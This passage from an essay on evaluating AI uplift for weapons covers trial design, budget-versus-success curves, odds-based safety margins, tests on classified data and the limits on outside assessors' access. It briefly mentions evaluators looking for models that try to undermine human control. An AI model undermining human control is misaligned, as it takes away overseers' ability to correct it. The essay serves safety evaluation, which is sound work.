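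Grading every step also gets more information from each person, provided the grades are accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues found misleading grades when they re-examined the DNA-assembly task in Active Site's trial. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the trial had counted 56 as choosing the right pieces of DNA, and only 12 finished, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded.

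The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of the 29 who chose the right pieces) rather than 21% (12 of all 56). Those 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with the right pieces. A future trial could check this by recording each wrong choice, then giving that person the correct pieces and letting them continue, so that it measures practical skill in everyone.

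Testing models without human participants is the cheapest way to vary data, scaffolds and budgets. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested language models on choosing which genes to examine in a series of laboratory experiments. In one condition, the models saw the results of earlier rounds. In the other, they saw only which genes they had already chosen. This comparison isolates the value of the results much better than Anthropic's RNA test, which also changed the time and token limits. Models from several families learned from the results, and a system that handed the later rounds to a specialised model trained to use such feedback learned from them better.

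Model-only runs can also use a real organisation's records. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from the files of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. An AI agent receives what the laboratory knew at some point in a project and has to choose the next experiment. Each answer is marked on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent can get partial credit. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria. The laboratory's decision may not have been the best one, so an agent with a better idea could lose marks.

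None of this measures uplift, because there are no people to compare, and simulated users are a poor substitute, as Bean's medical trial showed. But thousands of cheap runs could show, for example, that the archive matters a lot and the token budget hardly at all. Researchers could then drop the budget comparison and use their few experts to test the effect of the archive.

### Reporting a curve instead of a score

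A single score applies to only one budget, but attackers' budgets vary widely. Evaluators could instead run the same project at several budgets and plot one curve of results for teams with the model and another for teams without it. The figures below are invented.

| Total spending | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5.0 |
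| $100,000 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| $1 million | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 |
| $10 million | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1.2 |

A reader worried about a crime syndicate could read across the table to find the uplift at $1 million, RAND's limit for OC3, and one worried about a standard state operation could do the same at $10 million, RAND's limit for OC4. The table also shows that a team needs $10 million to reach a 60% chance of success without the model, but $1 million with it. Curves plotted against months instead of dollars would show how much time the model saves, which the current weapons thresholds mostly leave out.

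Money isn't the only resource, so a test would need separate curves for novices and experts, and for teams with and without an archive. Otherwise a reader might assume that an amateur with $10 million could do whatever a laboratory with the same budget can.

Researchers could learn much about how results improve with time from one trial by collecting every team's best design at the end of each week. The early results would understate what a team could do with a shorter deadline, because a team that knows it has eight weeks may spend the first one building tools.

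Some published charts plot scores against time without showing how a model's score changes when it has more time. Reilly and colleagues plot agents' scores against the time they took. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% in a median of five minutes per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5% in about 35 minutes. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the chart doesn't show what Astra would have scored with 35 minutes per task. Measuring that requires several runs of the same model at different time limits.

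The curve will also end well below the largest budgets. RAND puts its top level, OC5, at up to $1 billion, and no one will spend that much on a safety test.

### How large a safety margin?

A developer that keeps a model available for years has to allow for more skilled users and better scaffolds than those in the test.

One way to estimate the margin is to look at what happened to earlier models. Evaluators could retest ten of them a year after release, using the best methods available by then. Suppose the odds of success had typically doubled and, in the second-worst case, had risen fivefold. If a new model gives a team a 10% chance of success, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by five gives 5 to 9, or a 36% chance, which the developer could use as its cautious estimate. (Multiplying the odds, unlike multiplying the percentage, can never give a chance above 100%.)

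This method doesn't work if nobody succeeds, because multiplying zero by five gives zero. In that case, evaluators could start from the highest success rate that fits the data. For example, if 20 teams all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, based on a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

Testers can also estimate this gain by giving the model hints. Reilly and colleagues report that one-sentence hints revealed knowledge their agents had but weren't using. If a short hint turns a failure into a success, a better scaffold or a more experienced user might provide the same help within months. If a model fails even with detailed hints, it probably needs a larger improvement.

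Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for gains from extra computing, because performance tends to follow regular patterns as computing grows. They think gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, and even the current gains from restricted assets are difficult to establish. A project can also stall at one step for years until someone finds a way past it, and earlier scores wouldn't have predicted when. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 produced a jump of this kind.

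Margins can also be too large. Most of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed expected AI to help Active Site's novices much more than it did, so a margin based on expert opinion could have overstated the danger. If a developer applies separate fivefold margins for users, scaffolds and data, it multiplies the odds by 125, and almost any model will look catastrophic. It's better to estimate one margin for all three together, since the worst cases are unlikely to coincide.

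### When models change faster than trials finish

Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. In his post for METR, Righetti suggests running a large trial about twice a year, separately from the release schedule, and using the results to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted. When decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as new models appear. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model to an existing trial is fairly cheap.

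He limits this proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs either the trial results or a larger margin before release.

Researchers could reuse old trials by putting the questions that Active Site's novices asked in 2025 to a 2026 model and checking its answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written questions. But a better first answer would have changed what the novice asked next, so replaying old questions can't fully replace a new trial. Developers can help by keeping a fixed version of the model available during a trial, as Paskov and colleagues recommend.

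### Testing with secret data

Only the holders of classified data can measure what those data add. A developer could install a helpful-only model on a government's secure computers, where staff with security clearance would vary access to both the model and the data. The government could keep the data and the exact result secret, and tell the developer only whether the uplift was less than twofold, between twofold and fivefold, or more than fivefold.

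Some of the relationships needed for such a test exist. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models and have worked with Anthropic on its safeguards. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. The best-known public result of that work is a filter for dangerous nuclear questions rather than a measurement of uplift.

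Goemans and colleagues support developing tests with national security authorities, though an American result would be only weak evidence about Chinese or Russian archives. The government running the test might also want to use the model, which would give it a reason to hide a large gain from the developer, especially if the developer might then restrict the model. An outside auditor with clearance could reduce this problem, but the public would still have to trust the auditor.

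### What outside assessors can see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic began letting outsiders see much more of its internal evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR staff have employee-like access and will publish their risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio, which has the expertise to check the full scores and conversations from Anthropic's small expert trials.

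METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report under a high-access arrangement, covered a related question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It also shows how little of such an assessment may reach the public. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where they have to trust METR's reasoning without being able to check it. A public report on weapons uplift would probably include even less evidence, because that evidence could help attackers as well as competitors.

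OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. The team may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Neither project is about what a hostile state could do with a model.

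NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

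### The missing laboratory trial

The laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues discuss in their September 2026 review tested novices. No randomised laboratory trial comparing experts with and without a model appears to have come out by early December, and access to a company's files can't replace one.

A small pilot could be useful. Suppose 20 molecular biologists each did two four-week enzyme projects, one with the model and one without. If their scores on the two projects had a correlation of 0.6, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. Vaccaro's 2024 analysis found an average gain of 0.64 across many kinds of task, so the trial would probably detect a gain of typical size. If the biologists were instead split into two groups of ten, one with the model and one without, the gain would have to be about twice as large for the same chance of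 detection.

Paying the biologists $150 to $250 an hour for 40 hours a week would cost between $1 million and $1.6 million, excluding the laboratory. The pilot would leave out teamwork, private data and reorganisation of the work, which researchers could add in later rounds. Righetti argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because they will need several attempts to get the design right.
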